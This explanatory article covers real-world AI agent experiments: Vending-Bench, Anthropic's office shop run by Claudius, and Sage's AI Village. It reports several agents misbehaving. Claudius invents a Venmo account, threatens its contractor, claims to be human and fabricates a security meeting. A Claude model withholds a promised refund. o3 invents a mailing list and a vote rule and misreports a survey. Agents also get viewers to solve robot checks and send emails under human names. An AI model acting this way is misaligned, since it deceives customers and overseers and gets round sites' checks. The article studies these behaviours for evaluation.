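# Real-world experiments with AI agents: Project Vend, the AI Village and others like them

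## Agents, simulations and real-world experiments

In a real-world agent experiment, an organisation lets an AI system act on real people, money, accounts or goods and records what it does. The two best-known examples began in spring 2025. For Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For the AI Village, the American non-profit Sage put four models in a shared chat room, gave each a computer and asked them to raise money for charity while the public watched online. Other organisations have since tried similar experiments. Most of the published evidence comes from the organisers, who usually ran each set-up once, so many of the findings show that a behaviour can happen but not how often it would.

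### How an agent works

Every such experiment centres on a language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes an agent as a program that lets a language model take actions on its own to complete a task. In its simplest form, that program is a loop in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again.

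*How the AI Village works*, by Adam Binksmith, describes the loop that Sage uses to run the agents. Binksmith founded AI Digest, the Sage website that hosts the Village. The Village's server sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, its current goal, a menu of tools, its saved notes and the latest events. The model replies in a fixed format that picks one tool, such as a click at certain screen coordinates or a message to the group chat. If the model chooses a click, the server carries it out on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot and sends it in a new prompt, and the model picks its next action. Filling in one web form takes many turns of this loop, and an agent that has pressed the wrong button can find out only from the next screenshot.

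The scaffold is engineers' name for the software around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and the loop itself. A failure may come from the scaffold as much as from the model, which matters when interpreting the results. Early on, models from companies other than Anthropic kept missing the buttons they aimed at, so the team gave them a tool that returns a button's exact position, Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*The AI Village*). Later, Sage added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to the Village, using a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over four months, Binksmith and his colleagues noticed no major difference between the copies. That is reassuring, but it is the team's impression of only two agents, and they report no score.

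### Why a long-running agent needs notes

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent that works for weeks generates far more text than fits, so the scaffold has to drop some of it.

In most experiments on Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, the model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To keep track of anything older, it has a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a searchable database, and it must decide when to write to them and when to look things up. Backlund and Petersson found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business on the scratchpad but never read one back. They suggest the writing may have helped anyway, as a chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers) can.

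The Village avoids the problem by putting the notes in the model's prompt every time. After 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to "consolidate", which means writing down anything worth keeping from the current session. The server adds this entry to the agent's memory and starts a new session, whose prompt includes the memory but not the old session. Because the memory keeps growing, the agent must occasionally rewrite it to be shorter. The organisers urge it to keep as much as it can and reject absurdly short versions. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk that discusses the Village, describes agents as inheriting their own pasts in summary form.

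When an agent consolidates its memory, it loses sight of whatever it did not write down, including screenshots and the reasoning behind its choices. Each later rewrite of the notes drops more detail, with the same model judging what matters. One agent's notes no longer mentioned that it had a Twitter account, and it never posted again. Agents can search a record of the Village's history, but they have no reason to do so unless something makes them suspect a gap.

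An agent's notes can preserve mistakes as well as facts. Binksmith points out in the podcast that an agent may record something as true, later learn that it is false and correct it at the next rewrite, but this works only if the agent does learn that it was wrong. The first Village agents believed for weeks that they all shared one computer. They discovered on day 35 that each had its own, according to *Season 1 Recap* by Tekofsky, a member of the AI Digest team. Tekofsky attributes the error to weak situational awareness and does not trace it to the notes, but a summary that carries a wrong premise into every new session could easily preserve an error for that long.

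### Three degrees of exposure

Experiments with agents differ in what lies between the agent's action and somebody it might hurt, annoy or cost money.

In a simulation, software produces the customers, suppliers and money, and nothing outside is affected. During one Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent no goods. It emailed the supplier daily with shorter and shorter deadlines, finally giving it one second to pay $30,926.50. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, so no real person received the threats.

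In a staged setting, the people and goods are real, but the organisers stand between the agent and the outside world. In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's employees bought real snacks from the shop, but the agent's email tool could not send real email. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent's messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent and also sent people to restock the shelves. A foolish order therefore first reached someone who knew about the experiment.

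An agent with open access has its own email address and accounts, and its messages go to strangers. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* reports that within a week of the Village's launch, the agents had set up a Twitter account and a JustGiving donation page, which had raised $300. The Village's organisers held back payments longer than any other part of open access. In a comment under Daniel Kokotajlo's *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), one of them explained that the agents had no bank accounts because they would be very likely to leak the details through the livestream or their notes. The day before that comment, Google's model Gemini had tweeted its own Twitter password and been banned.

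These settings overlap. The office shop combined a fake email tool with a real web search, and an organiser can open an agent's channels to the real world one at a time. Still, how exposed the agent is to the real world largely determines who is harmed by its mistakes and whether they agreed to take part.

### Vending-Bench, the simulation behind the shop

Andon Labs published Vending-Bench in February 2025 to test whether an agent can keep doing an easy job for a long time, which ordinary benchmarks don't test. Each task in running a vending machine is simple, but doing all of them for months, over some 25 million tokens per run, is hard. Safety was another reason Backlund and Petersson chose a business, since many hypothetical scenarios of harm involve an AI system that can acquire money by itself.

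The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with twelve slots. It can search the web for products, read and send email, and check its balance and stock. For physical tasks, it instructs a helper agent, which stands in for a human worker and can fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each tool use moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. If the agent emails a real wholesaler, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the company's reply using information about it from the web, and the goods arrive some days later. Sales are calculated with a formula that starts from a normal price and sales volume for each item, cuts sales as the price rises, and adjusts for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer, with some random noise.

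A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which is the sum of cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did one five-hour run through a chat interface.

| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
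|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 67, the end of the run |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 65 |

The averages make the leading models look more reliable than they were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more than its starting $500 in only three of its five runs, and in one it sold nothing. In its best run it tracked daily sales for each product and worked out that weekends were busier, which the human player never noticed. There was only one human run, so we can't tell how much people's results vary, though the player thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they tried.

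Most of the bad runs began with the same small mistake. A supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to stock them. They would arrive only later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents pursued imagined causes instead. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business was closed, and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the scaffold told it to continue, it replied that the business was dead. In o3-mini's worst run, the model typed its commands as ordinary sentences, which no tool could execute, for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, but much later, while narrating its situation as a story, it noticed the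 date on a delivery email and went back to selling.

The data do not fit well with the idea that agents stop selling because their memory is full. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse than those with a smaller one. Nine averages are limited evidence, but they count against the idea that a larger memory alone would keep agents selling.

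Andon Labs has since replaced that test with Vending-Bench 2, which runs for a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance, again over five runs. The new version is also harder because suppliers act against the agent's interests, deliveries come late or never, and customers demand refunds, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,017 on this version, against $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Claude saved some of that money by promising a customer a refund and not paying it.

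The highest figure reported by August 2026 was Claude Opus 5's average balance of $11,182, but it isn't comparable with the other scores because it comes from a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines. The models could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, roughly eight times Claude Opus 4.6's result, but the published description doesn't mention any person playing the full year.

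Other simulations similar to Vending-Bench now exist. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark published in October, adds the task of running machines at many separate sites. Its survey of related work lists simulations of online shops, a supermarket and a warehouse shared by several stores.

### From the simulation to the world

Anthropic and Andon Labs treated the office shop as the next step after Vending-Bench, to see how the simulated results carried over to a physical business. The AI Village began with a proposal by Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, to give 100 agents a computer each, let each pursue its own goal in its own way, and stream the whole thing. He took the idea to Sage in August 2024. Sage tried it with four agents and gave them a shared goal.

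Kokotajlo calls the Village a qualitative benchmark because people learn from it by watching what agents do, much as they follow progress in image generators by looking at the pictures. In *My pitch for the AI Village* he argues that ordinary benchmarks miss several things. Their designers have already divided the problem into manageable tasks, whereas an agent told to raise money must work out what it can realistically attempt. Benchmarks rarely let an agent recruit people to help it. They also measure only behaviour that somebody thought to test for, while an open setting may reveal behaviour nobody expected. Kokotajlo admits that he is not neutral, because the project was largely his idea and he gave it $100,000.

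Experiments in open settings are hard to repeat. Andon Labs can run the same vending machine five times per model and compare the results, whereas the Village's organisers deliberately gave it a single continuous history. In replies to readers of *Season Recap of the Village*, they said they were presenting current abilities in an accessible way and hoped the Village would complement laboratory work by showing behaviour in a natural setting. When a reader pointed them to agents in the video game Minecraft, they answered that real-world goals were more informative because they were closer to office work.

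Vending-Bench shows what a simulation can leave out. In its first version, a formula determined whether customers bought, and they could not haggle, complain or ask for something odd. The second version, which Epoch AI describes as building on lessons from real deployments, added refund demands and hostile suppliers. Designers must think of such problems before a simulation can include them. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent and Sage's four fundraising agents dealt with real people, and the organisers of both projects wanted to learn what agents do in the world that a simulation does not show.

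## Spring 2025: Claude runs a small shop in Anthropic's office

The idea for the office shop came from Andon Labs. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, choose projects partly for fun, and they thought a physical version of Vending-Bench would be fun and possibly useful to science. Petersson recalls in *Reality*, a 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, that they expected vandals to wreck a machine in a public place. They instead pitched the idea to Anthropic, already a customer for their tests of dangerous capabilities, which gave them the space. They built the first version in about three days by reusing the Vending-Bench code and replacing the simulated parts, such as sales.

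The shop ran for about a month, and Anthropic published its account on 27 June 2025. The shopkeeper was an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that the team nicknamed Claudius to distinguish it from more ordinary uses of Claude. Speaking a year later, Petersson recalled the model as Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic's account is more reliable.

### Why Anthropic wanted a shop

Anthropic's first reason was economic. How much useful work a model can do depends on how long it can run without a person stepping in, and Anthropic wanted evidence about days and weeks of continuous work. Because a small shop is a simple business, failure would suggest that "vibe management" was not about to follow "vibe coding", the practice of letting a model write software while a person barely looks at the code. Success would suggest that existing firms could grow faster or new kinds of firm could appear, and would raise the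 question of lost jobs. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, later told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by To Vima, that the company chose a vending machine as the simplest real-world version of a business.

Anthropic also had a safety reason for the experiment. It already tests whether its models can do AI research, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. An AI system that could improve itself and earn money without human help would be, in Anthropic's words, "a striking new actor in economic and political life". Daniel Freeman, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, told TIME that the team wanted to understand the risks of a world in which models might control millions or billions of dollars on their own.

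The shop was little more than a mini-fridge, but Anthropic pointed out that criminals could use an agent that can buy, price and sell at a profit to finance other activities. More capable systems might one day have their own reasons to gather resources without oversight.

### The fridge, the tools and the staging

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets on top of it and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius was told that it owned a vending machine and should make a profit by stocking popular products bought from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It started with $1,000, according to TIME.

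The instructions also warned against oversized orders, since each slot in the machine held about 10 items and the storeroom about 30 of each product. They said Claudius was a digital agent, and that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. Anthropic also told Claudius that it could sell more than ordinary office snacks and drinks, which later cost the shop a good deal of money.

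Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product and how to answer customers. The table lists the channels it used and what each one connected it to.

| What Claudius used | What was at the other end |
|---|---|
| Web search | The real web |
| Email to wholesalers | Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler |
| Email to Andon Labs for physical help | Real workers, who came to the office to restock the shop |
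| A channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service | Anthropic employees, the shop's customers |
| Control of prices at the checkout | Real prices, which employees paid |
| Note-taking tools | A store for balances, cash-flow forecasts and other facts that would not fit in the context window |

The goods, the customers, the prices and the money were therefore real, and the supply side was staged, though nobody told Claudius so.

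Accounts of the email tool differ. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, says on his blog that the emails were intercepted and reviewed before they reached the outside world, which implies that some got out. Anthropic says the tool couldn't send real email, and The Decoder, a news site covering AI, also calls it simulated. Anthropic's version is more likely to be right, since it ran the experiment. If it is, no outside supplier dealt with Claudius, and the experiment could test how the agent treated customers but not how it would cope with suppliers who overcharged, delivered late or ignored a strange email.

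Backlund says in Latent Space that he and Petersson expected Claudius to choose snacks by studying which ones sold, buying more of those and occasionally trying something new. They had not designed the shop to take orders, but employees soon began placing them over Slack, often for things nobody had foreseen. The shop got an account on Venmo, an American payment app, so that customers could pay. Most of what Andon Labs learned came from these requests.

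### A month of trading

The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month, TIME reported. An older Claude model had on average made a profit in the Vending-Bench simulation, but the models and set-ups differed, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of running a real shop. One difference was that Anthropic's employees could argue with Claude, while the simulated customers could not.

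Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of typically Dutch products. It also acted on an employee's suggestion to take pre-orders for specialised items by announcing a "Custom Concierge" service on its Slack channel.

Employees began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Anthropic reports that it refused orders for sensitive items and would not give instructions for producing harmful substances. Freeman told TIME that staff tried and failed to buy methamphetamine, among other things. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts there were or how hard people tried, so the refusals don't show how Claudius would respond to someone determined.

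The same customers had far less trouble getting discounts and free goods. A request for a discount is harder to recognise as harmful than a request for an illegal drug, because it looks like an ordinary friendly message and the damage appears only in the accounts. Employees talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes over Slack, and it then let other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. Kevin Troy, a member of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told TIME that in many of the successful appeals, customers said it was unfair that a colleague had a code and they did not. Claudius also gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a metal cube.

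Among its discounts, Claudius offered all Anthropic employees 25% off. An employee pointed out that 99% of the customers worked at Anthropic, so the discount cut prices by about a quarter across the whole shop. Claudius would have had to list each item at a third above cost to break even. It called the employee's point excellent. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

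Claudius also made up a Venmo account and, for a time, told customers to send payments there. AI researchers call this kind of error, in which a model states something false as fact, a hallucination. Anthropic doesn't say whether anybody paid into the account.

The steepest fall on Anthropic's chart of the shop's value came from a purchase of metal cubes. An employee had asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees joined in, and Claudius was soon describing a new line of "specialty metal items". It ordered about 40 cubes, according to TIME, and sold most of them at a loss because it quoted prices without first finding out what the cubes would cost. They ended up as paperweights around the office. Customers plainly wanted the cubes, and Claudius could possibly have sold them at a high margin.

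Claudius hardly changed its everyday prices. It kept track of its stock and reordered when items ran low, but it raised a price because of strong sales only once, when Sumo Citrus, a large mandarin, went from $2.50 to $2.95. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

### One hundred dollars for a six-pack

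The clearest missed opportunity was a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which online shops in the United States sold for $15. According to Anthropic, Claudius answered that it would keep the request "in mind for future inventory decisions".

Before delivery and labour, the sale would have earned $85. The shop lost a little over $200 that month, so this one order would have made up about two-fifths of the loss. The Sumo Citrus price rise brought in 45 cents more per fruit, so Claudius would have had to sell 189 of them to earn $85 that way, and it had room for about 40 at a time. The offer may have been another joke, like the first request for a cube. But nothing in the published instructions stopped Claudius from asking for the money before it ordered the drinks, which would have prevented a loss if the offer was a joke.

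Anthropic's other examples describe an agent that gave customers too much, and an agent that only tried to please would have agreed to order the Irn-Bru. Claudius's reply is closer to what Andon Labs had hoped for. Petersson says in Latent Space that they wanted an entrepreneur who would stock a requested product only if, say, five other people asked for it too. That caution is sensible for a $3 drink competing for space in a small fridge, but not when the customer has already offered more than six times the cost. Claudius acted too readily on the cubes and not at all on the Irn-Bru, and in neither case does it seem to have worked out what the sale would earn, which takes one web search and a subtraction.

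### 31 March to 1 April

Anthropic reports that on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking plans with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius became, in Anthropic's description, "quite irked" and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". During the exchange, which continued overnight, Claudius claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs in person. From then on, it seemed to be role-playing as a human.

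On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. TIME quotes a message telling one employee that Claudius was at the vending machine and would be there until 10:30. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Anthropic says that Claudius was alarmed by the confusion over its identity and tried to send many emails to the company's security team.

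Claudius then realized it was April Fool's Day. Its private notes recorded a meeting in which Anthropic security supposedly told it that it had been modified to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic says that it does not understand what triggered the episode and that it isn't entirely clear how Claudius recovered. It acknowledges that Claudius had discovered parts of the set-up that were "somewhat deceptive". For example, the agent had been told it was using email when its messages went through Slack. The staged wholesaler was a larger deception. An agent that finds one of its instructions to be false has some reason to doubt the others, so the deception may have played a part. But that is a guess, and it doesn't explain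 why Claudius said it would be wearing a blazer.

The way the episode ended is worrying in itself. Employees correctly told Claudius that it was a language model, but if anything this added to its alarm. It returned to normal after producing a second false story that explained the first. Its notes contained a plausible account of a security meeting, and only people who knew that the meeting had never happened could tell that the account was false. Anybody supervising such an agent therefore needs to check its notes against other evidence.

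Retellings have simplified the story. According to the subheading of Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes*, the AI tried to fire its human workers before realising that it had no body. In Anthropic's account, Claudius threatened to switch to another restocking service, and it got over its confusion by inventing a meeting.

This one case shows that an agent can behave this way, but not how often agents will. Anthropic did not claim that it predicts an economy full of agents with identity crises, but drew three narrower worries from it. Behaviour like this could distress an agent's customers and colleagues. The speed with which Claudius turned on Andon Labs resembled other findings at Anthropic, in which models were so righteous and over-eager that they could endanger legitimate businesses. And if many agents ran on similar models, they might go wrong for similar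 reasons, and one failure might set off others. The shop gives direct, small-scale evidence for the first two worries, but with only one agent it could not test the third.

### Anthropic's diagnosis

Anthropic thought that most of the failures had causes it could fix, including Claude's training as a helpful assistant. The company speculated that this training made Claudius far too willing to grant customers' requests, especially for discounts. Petersson independently describes the same problem in Latent Space, saying that they tried to build an entrepreneur but Claudius just did whatever anyone asked. He thinks models of that period were trained so heavily as assistants that telling them to act like business owners could not overcome it. His view deserves some weight because he watched the shop closely, but neither he nor Anthropic tested the theory, for example by running the same shop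 with a differently trained model.

Another cause was the scaffold. Anthropic wrote that Claudius needed better search tools and had no customer relationship management system, which businesses use to track who has ordered what. Learning and memory were also "substantial challenges", as the return of the discount codes suggests.

For the near term, Anthropic proposed giving the agent stronger instructions and better tools, and having it regularly review how the business was doing. In the longer term, developers might use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes during training, to teach a model to make sound business decisions. Anthropic also expected general improvements in models to help, particularly in handling long stretches of text.

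This led to Anthropic's best-known conclusion from the experiment, that AI middle managers are "plausibly on the horizon". The word "middle" reflects how the shop worked, with an AI system telling people what to order and put on the shelves. Anthropic argued that an AI manager would not have to be perfect, but only match human performance at a lower cost in some cases. It left open whether such managers would replace existing jobs or create new kinds of business.

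### Do the failures support the conclusion?

The shop failed Anthropic's test. By Anthropic's reasoning, this suggested that vibe management was not yet here, and the company said it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business. The forecast about middle managers therefore rests on the belief that the causes of failure are fixable and that models will keep improving, rather than on the shop's results.

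Better tools could plausibly have prevented the losses on the cubes. If the scaffold had shown Claudius what it had paid for each item, or had rejected any price below that cost, Claudius could not have sold the cubes at a loss by accident. The invented Venmo account would have been even easier to prevent, because ordinary software can insert the correct payment details into every message so that the model never has to write them.

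Anthropic's account does not make clear why Claudius went back to offering discounts after deciding to stop. It may have lost track of the decision, in which case better notes would help. Or it may have remembered the decision and given in again when the next customer asked, and better notes would not fix that.

A customer told Claudius what they would pay for the Irn-Bru, and a customer pointed out the free drinks in the fridge next to its Coke Zero, so a missing tool doesn't explain either mistake. A better model might have acted on what it was told. Anthropic's argument here therefore depends on models improving in general, and the shop provides no evidence about that either way.

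Nobody knows what caused the identity episode, so nobody can say which improvement would prevent it. Anthropic's remedy, better performance over long contexts, is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. Backlund told Latent Space that his main lesson from Vending-Bench was, roughly, that very full context windows made models crash. He said AI companies were not yet training models for such long stretches of text, and that later models have the problem less. But he and Petersson had earlier reported only a weak link between a full memory and failing sales.

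Another problem with the claim about management is that Claudius managed very little. The people who carried out its instructions worked for Andon Labs and knew that they were part of an experiment. In the only known case of a worker contradicting it, Claudius was wrong and threatened to replace Andon Labs. One quarrel proves little about AI managers in general, but this one counts against the claim.

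Anthropic admits that its employees were not typical customers, since many of them set out to trick the shop. Ordinary office workers would probably have asked for fewer tungsten cubes. However, Anthropic's staff had little to gain beyond free snacks and amusement, and a real business meets people with more to gain. Willison wrote that he thought of gullibility as soon as he read about the experiment, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could be trusted not to trick the machine. On his reading, the weakness was easy to predict from the design. People will ask for discounts from an agent that sets prices and talks to anyone who writes to it, so it needs some way to refuse.

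Anthropic wrote that it had learned a lot from how close the shop came to success, but other commentators were harsher. Noor Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, objected that everything about the project seemed to show how bad AI is at managing things in the real world. Both views have some support in the shop's finances. The loss of about $200 was small, and a few better decisions would have erased it. But Claudius got those decisions wrong in a business that Anthropic had chosen for its simplicity, and it repeated one of the mistakes after a customer had explained the problem. A single month with a single model can't support Al-Sibai's verdict on AI in general, or Anthropic's "close to success" if it is read as a forecast.

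The organisers also stood to gain from the hopeful reading. Anthropic sells the model, and Andon Labs is working towards safe, autonomous organisations with no humans in the loop, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafés by June 2026. However, Anthropic published the embarrassing parts in detail, and PC Gamer, which enjoyed the failures, still called the company's post "surprisingly open". Even so, Anthropic released a chart, a set of anecdotes and part of the instructions, but not the full record of what Claudius did, so outsiders can't count how many sensible decisions went unreported.

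Anthropic said that an AI manager need only be competitive with a human at a lower cost to be adopted, but the experiment measured neither how Claude compared with a human nor what it cost. No person ran the same shop for a month with the same haggling customers. A human might also have lost money on tungsten cubes, but probably would not have falsely claimed to be standing beside the fridge, as Claude did. In its account of the experiment, Anthropic did not report what the model cost to run or how many hours Andon Labs spent acting as wholesaler, restocking shelves and correcting the agent.

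Anthropic had named the changes it expected to help, so the forecast could be checked later. In December 2025, after introducing newer models and better tools, Anthropic reported that the shop had become more successful but that employees were still exploiting Claude's eagerness to please.

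## April to summer 2025: AI Village agents raise money with the public in the chat

According to Binksmith, the AI Village began on 1 April 2025, the same day Claudius promised to deliver snacks while wearing a blue blazer. Unlike Claudius, the Village's agents had a public audience, and for the first few months any viewer could talk to them.

### Four computers and one open chat

Sage began with two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two from OpenAI, o1 and GPT-4o. Each had its own Linux computer with full internet access and could install any software. Each also had a Google account for email, shared documents and quick sign-in to many other websites. The agents ran for about two hours a day while the public watched their screens and conversation on the Village's website.

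The organisers withheld Google passwords and bank accounts from the agents because of the risk of a leak on the stream. An agent that was logged out had to write to a help-desk address or ask in the chat. By that summer, running the models cost Sage about $3,000 a month, Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution.

The agents and viewers wrote in the same chat, where the people who ran the project were not labelled. The agents had to work out who those people were and record it in their notes. Claude Opus 4, which joined in May, at one point kept a list of which viewers were helpful and which it should not trust, although the agents rarely dismissed anyone in the chat itself.

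### $1,984 for two charities

The organisers first told the agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as possible. The agents searched the web, o1 made a comparison spreadsheet, and they chose Helen Keller International, which runs vitamin A programmes. Later they added the Malaria Consortium for European donors who couldn't give to a charity based in the United States. According to Tekofsky, they raised $1,984, with $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

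Other totals circulate, partly because people counted at different times. Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment* gave $257 for the first week, and the $300 in Binksmith's launch post dates from about the same time. Tekofsky's headline rounds the final sum up to $2,000, and the $1,481 total leaves out the second charity. Tekofsky gives the fundraiser's length as 30 days and AI Digest gives it as 38, probably because the longer count includes weekends, when the agents did not run.

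Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work. It set up the donation page and a Twitter account, kept posting, held a public question-and-answer session, sent a press release and wrote a post for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good cost-effectively. Its most popular tweets were parodies in which mosquito executives panicked about donations to malaria prevention. Sage replaced the other three original agents with newer models as companies released them, so only Claude 3.7 Sonnet lasted the whole fundraiser.

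The other agents contributed much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to set up a JustGiving campaign while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was successfully setting one up. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, once for 12 hours at the start of a day's session, and nobody worked out why. Its replacement, GPT-4.1, gave the other agents wrong reports of what had happened, until the organisers asked it to pause again. o3, which replaced o1, made images for the campaign. The agents constantly had trouble sharing files, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got around this by sending a banner image through LimeWire, a file-sharing service.

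The agents had divided social media among themselves, and o1 took Reddit. Many Reddit communities let people post only after other users have upvoted their comments, so o1 first left comments to build up a score. Reddit suspended it for being a bot before it could post about the fundraiser, which was the first firm refusal the agents met from outside the Village. The people reading o1's comments had not agreed to take part in an experiment, though its plan was sensible and much like what a human newcomer would have done.

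Robot checks stopped the two Claude models for a different reason. Many sites ask new users to tick a box marked "I am not a robot", and both models refused, which was honest but hindered their own goal. By the summer, though, Claude models were asking viewers to solve such tests for them, and viewers did. The models thus avoided making a false statement, but a bot still ended up using an account the website had meant for a person.

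Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less careful about facts when it decided to thank the donors by email, reasoning that thanks encourage people to give again. It wrote the whole message in Gmail without considering whether it knew any donor's address, then made one up. A person had to explain that the address wasn't real and that troubleshooting wouldn't help. The mistake resembles Claudius's invented Venmo account, since in both cases the model lacked a detail and made up a plausible one.

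The agents spent much of their remaining time writing Google Docs about their plans and struggling to share them, although they could have typed the same text into the chat. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that he pointed this out to them. The agents agreed to ban Google Docs, but then began writing documents in LibreOffice, an office program on their own computers, where the other agents could not see them.

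Viewers also took up the agents' time by getting them to play Wordle, program an Arkanoid game, watch cat videos, plan a four-day trip to Warsaw and write maths exercises in Spanish for somebody's daughter. After viewers inspired an attempt at an OnlyFans page, the organisers had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned.

### Twenty-three people in a park

The organisers let the agents choose their second goal, and the agents wanted to write an interactive story. The organisers hinted that this was a little unambitious for a team of leading models, and the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. GPT-4.1 wrote the story, *Resonance*, within hours, but the project took about a month, most of it spent finding somewhere to read the story aloud.

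o3 took charge of the venue and assumed a budget that did not exist. Over 26 days it sent one email to a venue, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three and Claude Opus 4 sent four, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. One venue turned out to cost $7,500. A viewer suggested that venues might be ignoring the emails because an AI model had signed them, and the agents gave themselves human-sounding names. o3 became Olivia Zhao. Sage later told the agents to stop looking and simply pick a public park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

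Once the agents had a venue, they needed guests. o3 said they already had a mailing list of 93 people, but no such list had ever existed. When o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet misunderstood and created an empty file with that name. All four agents then searched for the contacts for four days, even though viewers repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk.

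Four days at two hours a day is eight hours, and Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, puts the loss at more than eight hours of every agent's time, over an eighth of the roughly 60 hours the whole goal took. She blames sycophantic agreement, meaning that the agents accepted o3's claim instead of challenging it. Their saved notes made the problem worse. Binksmith finally wrote to the agents that the list was imaginary, and that one of them had probably hallucinated it before they all saved it in their notes. Because of those notes, all four agents began each new session "remembering" the same list, and their agreement looked like confirmation.

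The open chat may also have made the agents less likely to believe viewers' corrections. The viewers who said that the list did not exist were writing in the same chat, with the same standing, as those who got the agents to look for cat pictures. The organisers have not tested this, but an agent that had learned to be wary of viewers would have had some reason to trust its own notes over them.

The agents did catch one of o3's inventions by checking a source. o3 had appointed itself head of operations, and viewers suggested that the agents hold an election. Opus voted for a new leader, Sonnet voted to keep o3, and Gemini missed the deadline. o3 declared that under the stated rules a missing vote counted in its favour, though there were no stated rules. It then claimed to have won a survey of people who had attended the event, without opening the responses. Sonnet opened them and found that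 the respondents preferred a rotating leadership. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that he could not tell whether o3 was scheming or only producing more business-like nonsense. The 93-person list was harder to disprove because nobody could find the file and no other document settled the question.

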